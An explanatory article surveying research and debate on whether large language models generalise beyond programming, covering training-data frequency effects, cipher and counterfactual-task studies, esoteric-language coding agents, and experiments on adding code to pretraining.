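# How far large language models generalise beyond programming and other well-trained domains

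## The claim that language models are useful only for programming

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People use products built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to draft letters, look things up, summarise documents and write programs. Some developers report getting working software from a short request, while people in other kinds of work report more mixed results. This contrast has led some observers to claim that the models are useful for programming and little else.

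### An argument on LessWrong

Early in 2025 Cole Wyeth, who studies mathematical idealisations of rational agents, posted a more radical suspicion on LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI. Wyeth wrote that AI companies spend heavily on making their models seem smart, especially to the technical enthusiasts who use them most. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, so Wyeth argued that these enthusiasts should expect the models to be less capable than they look. Wyeth guessed at a personal productivity multiplier of 0.99, because trying the models out took slightly more time than their occasional bug fixes saved.

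Replies to Wyeth varied. One commenter called the gains immense and was 95% certain that Wyeth was missing out on value. Another, who had tried persistently to use the models for research, mostly agreed with Wyeth but added qualifications. This commenter found that the models made things up almost every time an accurate answer would have mattered. They handled established mathematics well enough to serve as a study partner for a newcomer to a subfield, as long as the newcomer checked other references and did not ask for new implications. The commenter also found them decent at coding, though much less useful to a coder who was already expert in the task. The same commenter gave an example that fits badly with the view that the models are useful only for programming. An acquaintance claimed a tenfold gain in explaining technical ideas by writing one long, blunt document about common mistakes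 and having Claude turn it into polite replies to individual emails.

Wyeth had named one enthusiast, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter as thezvi, and a passage from the January 23 issue soon came up in the discussion. In that issue, *AI #100*, thezvi (2025) reported that AI did little to speed up writing, though it often helped with reading papers and thinking things through. For coding, it was "a huge multiplier" of more than tenfold. The passage follows a contrary anecdote, in which Paul Schrader, who wrote the film *Taxi Driver*, asked a model for Paul Schrader script ideas and found them better than his own.

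The participants in this exchange estimated their own productivity rather than measuring it, and the models they had in mind were several generations behind those of late 2026. Wyeth's view has also changed. Late in 2025 Wyeth wrote that agents were still not very useful outside coding, but that this might be a temporary problem of perception or of where companies had focused their training. In 2026 Wyeth conceded a bet about how long a task AI systems could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. The concession is limited evidence about usefulness outside programming, because METR's tasks closely resemble those of a standard software-engineering benchmark. Progress on such tasks does not show how well a model would do other work, such as preparing a tax return.

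### Three forms of the claim

The strong form of this claim is that language models have little value outside code, and few people hold it without qualification. The programmer Luke Kanies came close in an essay that Willison, a developer who keeps a long-running weblog on these tools, quoted in May 2025. Kanies found the models a huge help only in tracking down coding errors that a tired person keeps missing, which is a narrower use than programming as a whole. But Kanies was surprised to find them useful in several other areas too, so the claim seems too strong even by this account.

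The middle form of the claim is that models are useful only in training niches, the kinds of task that their training data or training rewards cover densely. Programming is the largest niche on this view, and established mathematics would be another. In support, Ruthenis argues in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* that current systems need far more data than a person does to acquire a given skill, and that they acquire the shallowest skill that fits the data. Ruthenis describes them as not literally lookup tables, but as close to lookup tables as they can be.

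The opposing view is that language models are broadly capable and their ability just shows up in code first. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, expressed a similar view in his reply to the Schrader anecdote: "Everyone will have their Lee Sedol moment at a different time." (Lee Sedol is the Go champion who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo program in 2016.) Brown thought Schrader was just early, and expected competitive programmers to have their moment within a couple of years and other writers to have theirs too.

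The middle form is compatible with models drafting good cover letters, since the web is full of them. It differs from the denial on tasks for which nobody has gathered data or built a reward. If the middle form is right, each new field needs its own expensive effort to gather data or build rewards, whereas if the denial is right, the next general advance will improve performance in most fields at once, including some that no company was targeting.

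### How a model is made

Both positions rest on a picture of training, which has two main stages.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Engineers split a huge corpus of text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next token more probable. The procedure minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty at a position is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 0.11 when p is 0.9. The procedure treats code, recipes and court judgments the same way, except that kinds of text that make up more of the corpus contribute more of the adjustments.

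Post-training covers everything after that. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, typically a question paired with the kind of reply its makers want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be a reward model, which is a second model trained on human preferences, or an ordinary program that checks whether the answer is correct, for instance by running code the model wrote.

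Wyeth's suspicion applies most strongly to the reward model. If people prefer answers that sound confident and clever, a reward model trained on their choices will reward those qualities. Tone doesn't affect the result when a program checks code by running it, though the check is only as good as its tests. Reinforcement learning has also become more important since the LessWrong exchange. In a review of 2025, Willison attributed most of that year's progress to much longer reinforcement-learning runs on models of roughly unchanged size.

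The same review reports that every notable laboratory released a "reasoning" model in 2025, one that works through a problem at length before it answers. Early demonstrations involved logic puzzles and counting letters in a word, which Willison had little need for. The extra training proved useful in practice when these models were given tools, because they could then plan and carry out jobs with several steps.

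A model running this way is an agent. The surrounding software, called the harness, sends the model a goal and a list of tools. The model replies with an action, such as a search or a command. The harness carries it out and returns the result as text, and this repeats until the job is done or the budget runs out. A coding agent mainly writes code, runs it and reads the output. Much of what people said about "language models" in early 2025 was about models used in a chat window, and it may not hold for an agent that can run its own work and see when it fails.

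### Transfer, coverage and usefulness

Arguments about whether skill at code generalises tend to confuse transfer, coverage and usefulness. Transfer is a change in performance on one kind of task caused by training on another. Coverage is how well the training data represented a kind of task. Usefulness is whether a person ends up better off from using the model.

A use reported in *AI #100* illustrates the difference between transfer, coverage and usefulness. A homeowner dealing with an insurer after the California wildfires had chatbots analyse every legal document before signing it. One trap in the paperwork was an instant digital payment that required the claimant to waive the right to sue. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether training on code helps a model spot such waivers. Before that training, the model finds the hidden waiver in 70 documents out of 100. After training on programming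 problems alone, it still finds 70, so the training did not transfer to this task. The model did well even before the code training because its earlier training data covered the subject, as the web holds many policies, consumer guides and legal explainers. The model is quite useful to the homeowner, who might otherwise have signed without reading, but a lawyer who must read every line anyway, and answer for it, may gain almost nothing.

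If the score had risen to 80, transfer would be the natural explanation, but only if the programming problems contained no contract-like text. If some of them asked for a program that extracts clauses from insurance policies, part of the gain would come from coverage of contract-like text in training, not from transfer. Comparing two finished commercial models cannot separate the two effects, because the models differ in many ways and their makers do not publish the training data.

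Even in programming, a large gain on one task can be a small gain on the whole job. In August 2025 Willison, a strong advocate of these tools, estimated that they made typing code two to five times as fast, but added that typing code is a small part of a software engineer's job. Under Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, if a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest is unchanged, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. If typing code is one fifth of the job and becomes five times as fast, the whole job becomes about 1.19 times as fast. Even if typing took no time, the job would be only 1.25 times as fast. A tenfold gain overall requires speeding up at least nine tenths of the job.

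Organisations add bottlenecks of their own. In the LessWrong discussion *How much are LLMs actually boosting real world programmer*, one commenter imagines a firm where each task takes a day from an analyst, a day from a programmer and a day from a tester. If the programmer becomes five times faster, the firm finishes no more tasks, because the analyst and the tester work no faster. A newsletter writer's tenfold gain on coding is therefore compatible with a modest gain for a professional engineer and none for the engineer's employer. Similarly, a small measured gain in a field such as accountancy is only weak evidence that the model is bad at accounts.

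### Why programming might be a special case

Public repositories hold enormous amounts of code, much of it alongside documentation, bug reports and forum answers that explain in ordinary language what the code does and why it broke. Pretraining data therefore includes the problem, the solution and the discussion together. Plenty of other work is not recorded this way. For example, nurses rarely write down how they decide which patient to see first.

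Code also comes with automatic tests, which supply a reward during training without a human judge and let users check with little effort whether an answer works. In other work, judging ideas can be the main task. Willison (2024) quoted someone who got little value from the models because the hardest part of their work was telling correct ideas from plausible but wrong ones. A model that supplies more plausible ideas gives that person more to check.

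Feedback on code is also quick and arrives as text. When a program is faulty, a coding agent gets an error message within seconds and can act on it, whereas disappointing sales from a faulty marketing plan appear some months later and have a dozen other possible causes.

Finally, the people who build language models are programmers who build tools for themselves, so they quickly notice when a coding tool is bad and know how to fix it. A model equally capable at probate law might go unnoticed because nobody had written the harness for it. Programmers are also among the heaviest users of the models and among those who discuss them most online, as Wyeth's remark about the target audience implies, so user reports focus on code regardless of what the models can do.

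These reasons do not all support the same form of the claim. Abundant text and automatic tests would make the models actually better at code than at other things, as people who hold the middle form expect. Developers building for themselves would produce a gap in products and publicity while the models' underlying ability was much more even, which would support denying the claim. Quick feedback could support either view, because it helps the model learn and also helps the user catch the model's remaining mistakes.

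### What evidence would count

The strong form of the claim is the easiest to refute. A few solid measurements of large gains in work that involves no code would be enough, provided they measure finished work, time or money. Users' enthusiasm alone would not be enough, because Wyeth's argument was that companies train the models to impress their users. Careful trials that found gains only in programming would support the strong form, together with records showing that people in other occupations try the tools and then stop using them.

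The middle form would gain support if models did well on versions of a task that are common in the training data and much worse on rare versions that people find no harder. It would also gain support if a laboratory trained a model hard on one field and improved its performance only there. Improvement on tasks remote from anything in a model's post-training, by more than its pretraining can account for, would be evidence against it. However, a sceptic can reclassify any success as a niche after the event. In 2025, when Claude was struggling to play the video game *Pokémon*, one sceptic on LessWrong said in advance that an eventual win would prove little, because the training data already included discussions of how a model should play the game and the harness would account for much of the success. Both objections are reasonable, but no result can count against the middle form unless its defenders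 name the niches before the results come in.

If the claim is wrong because language models have broad ability that shows first in code, the gap between code and other fields should close as models improve, and models that are better at code should generally be better at unrelated work. A gap that stayed as wide from one generation to the next would be evidence against this view, especially in a field where companies had invested heavily and results were easy to check. A gap in a neglected field would be much weaker evidence, since nobody has yet built the harness or given the model the documents that a human worker would have.

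## How the frequency of a task in training data shapes performance

Pretraining minimises the average loss over the whole corpus, so common kinds of text count for more than rare ones. If one kind is 100 times as common as another, improving predictions on the common kind lowers the average loss 100 times as much as an equal improvement on the rare kind. Because the model has a fixed number of parameters, training tends to use them for common tasks first, even when a rare task is no harder.

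### Shifting letters by 13 and by 12

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, returning to A after Z. With a shift of 13, "Well" becomes "Jryy". W is letter 23, 23 + 13 is 36, and 36 − 26 is 10, which is J. With a shift of 12, "Well" becomes "Iqxx", and anyone who can do the first shift can do the second.

A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Forum users hide spoilers and puzzle answers with a shift of 13, which is convenient because 13 is half of 26, so applying the same shift again reveals the text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) estimated that a shift of 13 is over 100 times as common as a shift of 12 in internet text.

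A model could handle shift-cipher text by learning the general procedure, or by learning a table of 26 letter pairs that works only for a shift of 13. The table predicts most of the shift-cipher text in the corpus, so training does little to push the model towards the general procedure. Ruthenis expects models to stop at shallow skills like this one.

McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same sentence in two ciphers, one that shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet and one that shifts it 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded the 13-place version as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." It decoded the 12-place version as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English and starts with the right letter, which suggests that GPT-4 was partly guessing a likely sentence.

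Bayes' rule explains the guess. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output). If the model knew the cipher perfectly, P(input | output) would be zero for every sentence but the right one, and it wouldn't matter how common that sentence was. But if the model knew the cipher only roughly, it might treat the scrambled letters as only five times as probable under the right sentence as under a wrong one. If the wrong sentence were 20 times as common in English, it would then come out four times as probable as the right one. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that accuracy would depend on both how common the task is and how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text.

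### Tests on the models of 2023

In their main cipher test, McCoy and colleagues encoded 100 news sentences with every shift from 1 to 25. They told the models which shift applied and showed them an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences at a shift of 1, 76% at a shift of 3 and 51% at a shift of 13. These are the three most common shifts in C4, a public corpus of web text. On every other shift, including 2, GPT-4 scored below 3%. Among the top three, it did worst on 13, even though 13 is by far the most common in C4. GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of shifts.

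The researchers built similar pairs from other tasks, keeping the procedure the same and changing only a detail that affects how often the task appears online.

| Task | Common form | GPT-4 accuracy | Rare form | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a word from a list of words | Take first letters | 76% | Take second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
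| Apply a formula | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Encode into a play language | Pig Latin | 39% | Invented variant with a different ending | 13% |

Alphabetical order appears on web pages about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order appear about equally often, which made number sorting a useful control. GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing the order was evidently not what made reverse alphabetical sorting difficult.

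GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how probable the answer was. When it decoded text with each letter shifted 13 places in the alphabet, its accuracy was 51% if the hidden sentence was ordinary English and 13% if it was a jumble of words.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues took 11 tasks that models did well and changed one assumption behind each. One altered task was two-digit addition in base 9, where 27 + 35 makes 63, because 7 + 5 is one nine and three left over. Another was programming in "ThonPy", an invented language identical to Python except that it counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. Others involved guitars with altered tunings and chess games that start with the knights and bishops swapped.

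A model might fail such a test only because it ignored the changed rule, so Wu and colleagues added a simple check for each task, such as asking for the next number after a given one in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the changed tasks than on the originals. GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 also did worse. Some arithmetic scores fell from near-perfect to near-zero. When the models added numbers, how common a base was mattered more than how close it was to ten. Every model did better in bases 8 and 16, which are used in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Showing GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap in addition but did not close it, and the benefit was levelling off by the sixteenth.

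Wu and colleagues accept that the changed tasks may sometimes be inherently harder. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and a musician asked for a melody in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key and then convert it. This weakens the base-11 result more than it weakens the comparison between shifts of 13 and 2. They also found that models scored above chance on most of the changed tasks, and that models that did better on the ordinary version usually did better on the changed one. They concluded that models both reason and recite, in proportions that vary by task.

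Corpus counts alone can't show whether frequency improves performance, because people might write more about tasks that are easier to learn. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) tested this directly with two synthetic tasks, a comparison task and modular addition, by mixing each into pretraining data at chosen frequencies and training models of several sizes. The larger models learned the tasks at low frequencies and the smaller ones did not. So frequency does affect what a model learns, but larger models can learn a task at a lower frequency, and part of the gap measured in 2023 should shrink with scale alone.

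### What remains in reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was an early reasoning model, trained by reinforcement learning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reran part of their earlier tests on o1 and found that most of the gap between common and rare forms of a task had disappeared. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters, the common form, and 99.9% with second letters, the rare form.

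Perfect scores can hide a difference in difficulty, so the team made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 again sorted it much better in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the hidden sentences were improbable, it decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12. It also used far more hidden reasoning tokens on the rare forms of the cipher and the acronym task, even where accuracy was equal. Answer probability still had a large effect, with cipher accuracy rising from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

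Writing out the steps seems to help with Caesar ciphers. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) reports tests of GPT-4o, which does not have o1's training. At a shift of 6, GPT-4o decoded English passages with 80% accuracy when it listed the letter mappings as it went. When encoding at the same shift, it gave only a final answer and got none right. When asked to write a lookup table before answering, it produced a correct table essentially every time but got only 10% of the English passages right at a shift of 6. GPT-4o could therefore state the rule for that shift but had trouble applying it letter by letter, which is much easier when the model has trained on that shift.

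Language models have had less trouble with different number bases since 2023. In an experiment in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem regardless of the base.

Reasoning models had more trouble with problems that look like famous ones but are different. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) made subtle changes to the conditions of 158 school-level problems. Scores often fell by more than 60% for the best models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high, and long reasoning did not seem to help. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind and Princeton, found the same with well-known puzzles made trivially easy. Models that solved the original tended to fail the easy version, even when they could solve other problems that needed the same logic.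 Frequency hurts differently here than with the cipher, because the model has seen the original problem so often that it answers that instead, and extra thinking doesn't help if it starts from the wrong question.

Newer work finds smaller effects in the same direction. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for generating better prompts. The method helped most on uncommon cipher shifts, probably because its prompts spelled out what to do when a letter passes Z. It also helped some weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini on its low setting, so those models were still making errors. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested whether models can judge grammar when the words are rare. On one of the most affected constructions, a passive, average accuracy fell from 91.4% with common words to 76.2% with the rarest. The paper attributes the drop to several causes, including unfamiliarity with how a rare word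 is used, and not only to lost knowledge of grammar.

For reasoning models, little of the 2023 gap remains on short, clearly stated versions of these tasks. It persists in longer or less natural versions, in problems that resemble a famous original, and in the amount of reasoning a model needs. Most of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap is probably smaller in current ones. Researchers have to estimate from public corpora how common a task was in a commercial model's training data. As of August 2025, *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) identified only two model families, OLMo and Pythia, with fully open and indexed pretraining data.

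### Retrieving an answer and learning a procedure

A model might do better on frequent tasks because it has seen the answer many times or because it has seen many worked examples of the method. Only the method helps with a new case. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to distinguish these explanations by tracing a model's answers back to the documents it had learned from.

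The direct way to measure a document's influence is to delete it from the corpus, retrain the model and see how the answer changes. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. Ruis and colleagues estimated the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics. The score of a document is

influence = −gₐᵀ H⁻¹ g_d

where g_d is the direction in which the document pulls the model's parameters (the gradient of its loss), gₐ is the direction that would make the answer more probable, and H is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. A score of 1 means that the document raised the log-probability of the answer by 1. H is far too large to compute for a model with billions of parameters, so the team used an approximation. They checked the approach on a smaller training set: removing the documents with the highest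 scores and retraining hurt accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

Researchers estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, influenced the answers of two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones (two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or linear equations). For each question, the researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. For the smaller model, they found it for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

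For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did contain answers to individual steps, but the documents with those answers ranked low, meaning the models had not relied on them much. The highly ranked documents usually showed the method instead. For the slope questions, documents explaining how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger.

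A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. This was mostly not true of factual questions, where each answer depended on its own few documents. The influence also mostly did not extend across different kinds of mathematical question, so a document that helped with slopes did not generally help with linear equations. The models had learned methods that carry over to new numbers, but Ruis and colleagues found little sign of a more general skill behind them. This gives some support to the view that models are useful only in the niches they were trained on, though it means a niche covers more than a set of memorised answers.

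Code was over-represented among the influential documents for mathematical questions. The programming forum network StackExchange supplied about ten times as many of these documents as chance would predict, and other code sources about twice as many. This does not show how adding more code to the corpus would affect performance on other tasks.

These results seem to conflict with the cipher results, where GPT-4 had seen a method many times but could not apply it to a neighbouring shift. One reason may be that Ruis and colleagues kept only kinds of mathematics that the models already got right at least 80% of the time, which excludes anything like a shift of 12. The study shows that models can learn a general method when the corpus has many varied examples of it. Web pages about slopes use many different numbers, whereas most text in a shift cipher uses one of three shifts. The study covered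 only a sample of the corpus and ignored post-training. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models could be relying on rare documents outside the sample, though they think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

### Rare programming languages

Programming is the best-covered domain in training data, but coverage varies widely between languages. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) compared four models on three benchmarks in nine languages, measuring the share of tasks solved on a single attempt (pass@1). The models did well in Python and Java. Their results were less consistent in R, Lua, Haskell, Julia and Racket, which have much less public code, but in several cases they scored about as well as in the popular languages. They did far worse in Gleam and MoonBit, which have almost no public code. Popularity alone did not determine how well the models did in each language,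 and the paper suggests that a rare language may benefit from its similarity to a common one.

More extreme cases come from esoteric languages, designed as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck programs use only eight symbols, which move a pointer along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 short programming problems in each of five such languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python or JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in the esoteric languages in any condition.

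These models had the language's full documentation in the prompt, but that alone did not close the gap. Adding three solved examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Taking the best of eight attempts barely helped. The 11.2% came from GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, a language whose programs run across a two-dimensional grid, when the model could see the interpreter's output and revise its program up to five times. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the programs usually parsed but often did the wrong thing. In Whitespace, Shakespeare and Unlambda (a language whose programs consist of functions applied to other functions), most did not run.

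Coding agents improved on these results within months. In an early result on the EsoLang-Bench project page, OpenAI's agent Codex solved 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) then tested six agents on the same problems in four of the languages. Each agent could edit files, run code as often as it liked and keep its files from one problem to the next, and it had three chances to submit an answer to hidden tests. GPT-5.4 on its highest reasoning setting solved 99.7% of the problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard test built from real Python projects, the same six agents scored within 6.6 points of one another.

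| Language | Public GitHub repositories | GPT-5.4, documentation only | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 98.8% | 15.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 70.0% |

Python has about 685,000 repositories by the same count. Sonnet did worst in the most common of the four languages, so rarity alone can't explain the results. Brainfuck is also very hard to write, for people as well as for models. The original comparison with Python therefore mixed the effects of rarity and difficulty, and the fall from 100% to 11% overstates the effect of rarity by an unknown amount.

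The strongest agents often avoided writing the hard languages directly. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, they wrote and debugged Python programs that generated the required code, a technique called metaprogramming that the prompt had not suggested. On one problem, Opus first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test. Python let the agent name memory cells and reuse working pieces, which raw Brainfuck doesn't allow.

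When Sharma and colleagues banned agents from using other languages to generate Brainfuck code, Opus went from solving 64 of the 80 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Generators in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as Python in most cases, so the benefit came from access to a familiar language. Even with the ban, GPT-5.4 solved about 36% of the problems, far more than the 2.5% it solved from documentation alone. Being able to run and test code accounts for much of that difference, though the agents also had more attempts and could keep their notes and files.

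Sharma and colleagues also tried to teach weaker agents to build generators. With written advice to do so, Sonnet's score in Brainfuck stayed at 12 of 80. A small library of Python helper code, with no solved problems in it, raised the score to 64. With the library, GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only went from 4 to 7. Working code helped the mid-level agents more than advice did, while the weakest agent could make little use of either.

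Tools can therefore help strong agents close most of the gap that remains after they are given documentation and examples, by turning a rare task into a common one. This requires an exact description of the rare language and an interpreter that shows immediately whether a program works. Sharma and colleagues chose esoteric languages to stand in for companies' in-house languages and configuration formats, which are also scarce in public code. Many of these have patchy documentation, and a mistake in a configuration file may only show up after the system is live, so the agents' scores are probably a best case for that kind of work.

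## What training on code does for other tasks

The agents that solved Brainfuck problems by way of Python were using their coding skill during the task. Training on code could also make a model better at tasks that involve no programming. Developers act as if it does. Meta, for example, raised the share of code in its pretraining data from 4.5% for Llama 2 to 17% for Llama 3. *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a consensus among practitioners, based on little controlled evidence, that code plays a vital role in general performance. If the practitioners are right, what models learn from code, their best-covered domain, transfers to other tasks, which would count against the view that models are useful only in their training niches.

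### Why code might help elsewhere

Consider a very short Python program:

```
total = 0
for price in [4, 7, 9]:
    total = total + price
print(total)
```

Notebooks and test files often record a program's output next to the program. If the variable `total` starts at 0 and becomes 4, then 11, then 20, a model can reliably predict the output "20" only if it keeps track of the value. A model rarely needs to do this to predict ordinary prose. A sentence such as "the bill came to 20 euros" usually leaves out the sum, so the model can do fairly well by guessing a plausible amount. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) make the related argument that code is more logical and less ambiguous than ordinary text.

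Code must also nest correctly, with balanced brackets, paired quotation marks and each key before its value. According to *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), a paper on tool use in small models, code corpora contain billions of examples in which these constraints almost always hold.

Some support for this comes from meaningless artificial data. In *PRECOCIAL* (2026), Gu, Payani and Ellis review experiments in which models train first on strings that follow strict nesting rules, or on simple simulated processes, and only then on language. In one of them, a model with a billion parameters needed 33% fewer tokens of ordinary text to reach the same loss. They attribute the benefit to the data's abstract structure and think its content doesn't matter. But the early training mostly speeds up later learning. In their own experiments, on models of 0.69 million parameters, their best artificial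 data had a large advantage over the alternatives early in the later training, but this had mostly disappeared by the end. Such a head start may matter little to a company that trains on trillions of tokens.

### What a fair test holds constant

The easy way to study the effect of code is to compare a finished code model with its ordinary sibling, such as Code Llama with Llama 2. Code Llama is Llama 2 after further training on code, so it has seen more data in total, and any gain could come from the extra volume. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, separate two better designs. In the competitive design, code replaces text and the total stays fixed. In the additive design, the text stays fixed and code comes on top, so that

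N_total = N_text / (1 − m)

where m is the share of code. With their starting point of 132 billion tokens of text and a code share of 25%, the competitive model sees 99 billion tokens of text and 33 billion of code. The additive model sees all 132 billion tokens of text plus 44 billion of code.

Both designs have a weakness. A competitive model may do badly on history questions only because it was trained on less text about history. An additive model is trained on a third more tokens than its text-only counterpart, so Petty and colleagues also trained text-only models on the same number of tokens, 176 billion.

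Neither design fully separates transfer from coverage. Petty and colleagues kept the comments in their code, which are ordinary English and often explain what the next few lines do. They suspect that this pairing of code with a description may be an important part of any benefit.

### Pretraining with more and less code

In an early experiment of this kind, Ma and colleagues trained a Chinese-language model of 2.6 billion parameters on about 100 gigabytes of text and 50 gigabytes of Python. They compared it with two existing text-only models, one of the same size and one of 13 billion parameters. The model trained on code scored higher than the text-only model of the same size on all six tests, including questions from China's judicial examination (28.7% against 27.0%), analogies (36.1% against 32.2%) and science questions (46.1% against 45.9%). On logic, the smaller text-only model scored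 36.4%, the model trained on code 40.9% and the 13-billion-parameter model 45.5%. These scores match 8, 9 and 10 right answers out of 22, so the gain on logic may come from a single question.

Adding code to the later instruction-tuning data improved performance in law but reduced it in science and analogies. Ma and colleagues concluded that code helps general reasoning mainly when it is included in pretraining.

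The pretraining comparison added code to the text data and included no text-only model trained on the same number of tokens. Petty and colleagues point out that the model with code trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text-only model on about 26.5 billion. The two also differed in optimiser settings and in the number of attention heads, a feature of the network's design. Sixty per cent more training could by itself produce gains of a point or two.

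Aryabumi and colleagues trained six models of 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the tokens. Their reasoning score averages results on benchmarks such as sentence completion and question answering, and their world-knowledge score comes from two sets of trivia-like questions. All changes below are relative to the text-only model, so a gain of 3.4% on a score of 40 means a score of about 41.4.

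| Share of code | Reasoning in ordinary language | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | roughly maintained | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

The reasoning gain is small. Surprisingly, though, the model reasoned about as well as before on these tests even with three quarters of its training text replaced by code. Its knowledge fell steadily, as expected, because source files contain few facts about the world.

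The paper's larger and better-known figures come from changing the order of the data. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code, then on 200 billion tokens that were 90% text, beat a text-only model with the same total by 8.8% on reasoning. Another, which began on an even mix of code and text before moving to mostly text, gained 8.2% on reasoning and about 4% on world knowledge. So, at least at this size, a model that finished its training on mostly text could keep the reasoning benefit of code without losing world knowledge. Models with 2.8 billion parameters ranked in the same order. Better code also helped. In models trained only on code, replacing a tenth of the web code with synthetic Python problems that had passed formal checks raised reasoning by 9%.

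At about the same time, Petty and colleagues trained models of 374 million parameters, five on each mixture. Code made up as much as 90% of the data in the competitive design and 50% in the additive one. They fitted a line through the results from all the mixtures to test whether performance changed steadily with the share of code.

Performance rose on tasks with code-like output. In one such task, the model turns "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into a formal expression that marks who ate what. The test sentences combine familiar words and structures in ways absent from the fine-tuning examples. On the structurally hard cases, the fitted performance line rose by 14.7 points from no code to all code in the competitive design and by 16.5 in the additive one, so a model with 25% code would gain about four points. On these cases, models trained with code also beat text-only models trained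 on the same volume of data.

Petty and colleagues found that training on code made models better at putting the right words in the right places. It barely improved how well they balanced brackets, which would have been the obvious explanation for the gains. This is stronger evidence for a general benefit than better formatting would have been.

Multi-digit arithmetic improved too, and more so with longer numbers. In the competitive design it peaked at a code share of 40% to 50%.

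As the proportion of code in the training data increased, models became less accurate at other tasks, including turning active sentences into passive ones, finding the shared meaning in a group of related words, working out what a speaker implied, and answering general-knowledge questions such as how many legs horses have. Accuracy fell even in the additive design, where every model was trained on the same amount of natural-language text. Petty and colleagues suggest that models learn linguistic structure less well when language makes up a smaller proportion of their training data, even if the absolute amount stays the same.

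Petty and colleagues tested whether the pattern could be due to chance by shuffling the code shares within each task of BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tests, and refitting the lines. For multiple-choice tasks in the competitive design, the real slopes were more spread out than the shuffled ones (p = 0.0002), and the top quarter of slopes was higher (p = 0.006), but the average slope was not significantly different. These results fit the narrower claim that code makes a model's abilities more uneven and helps a lot on some tasks better than they fit the paper's conclusion that code tends to help in aggregate.

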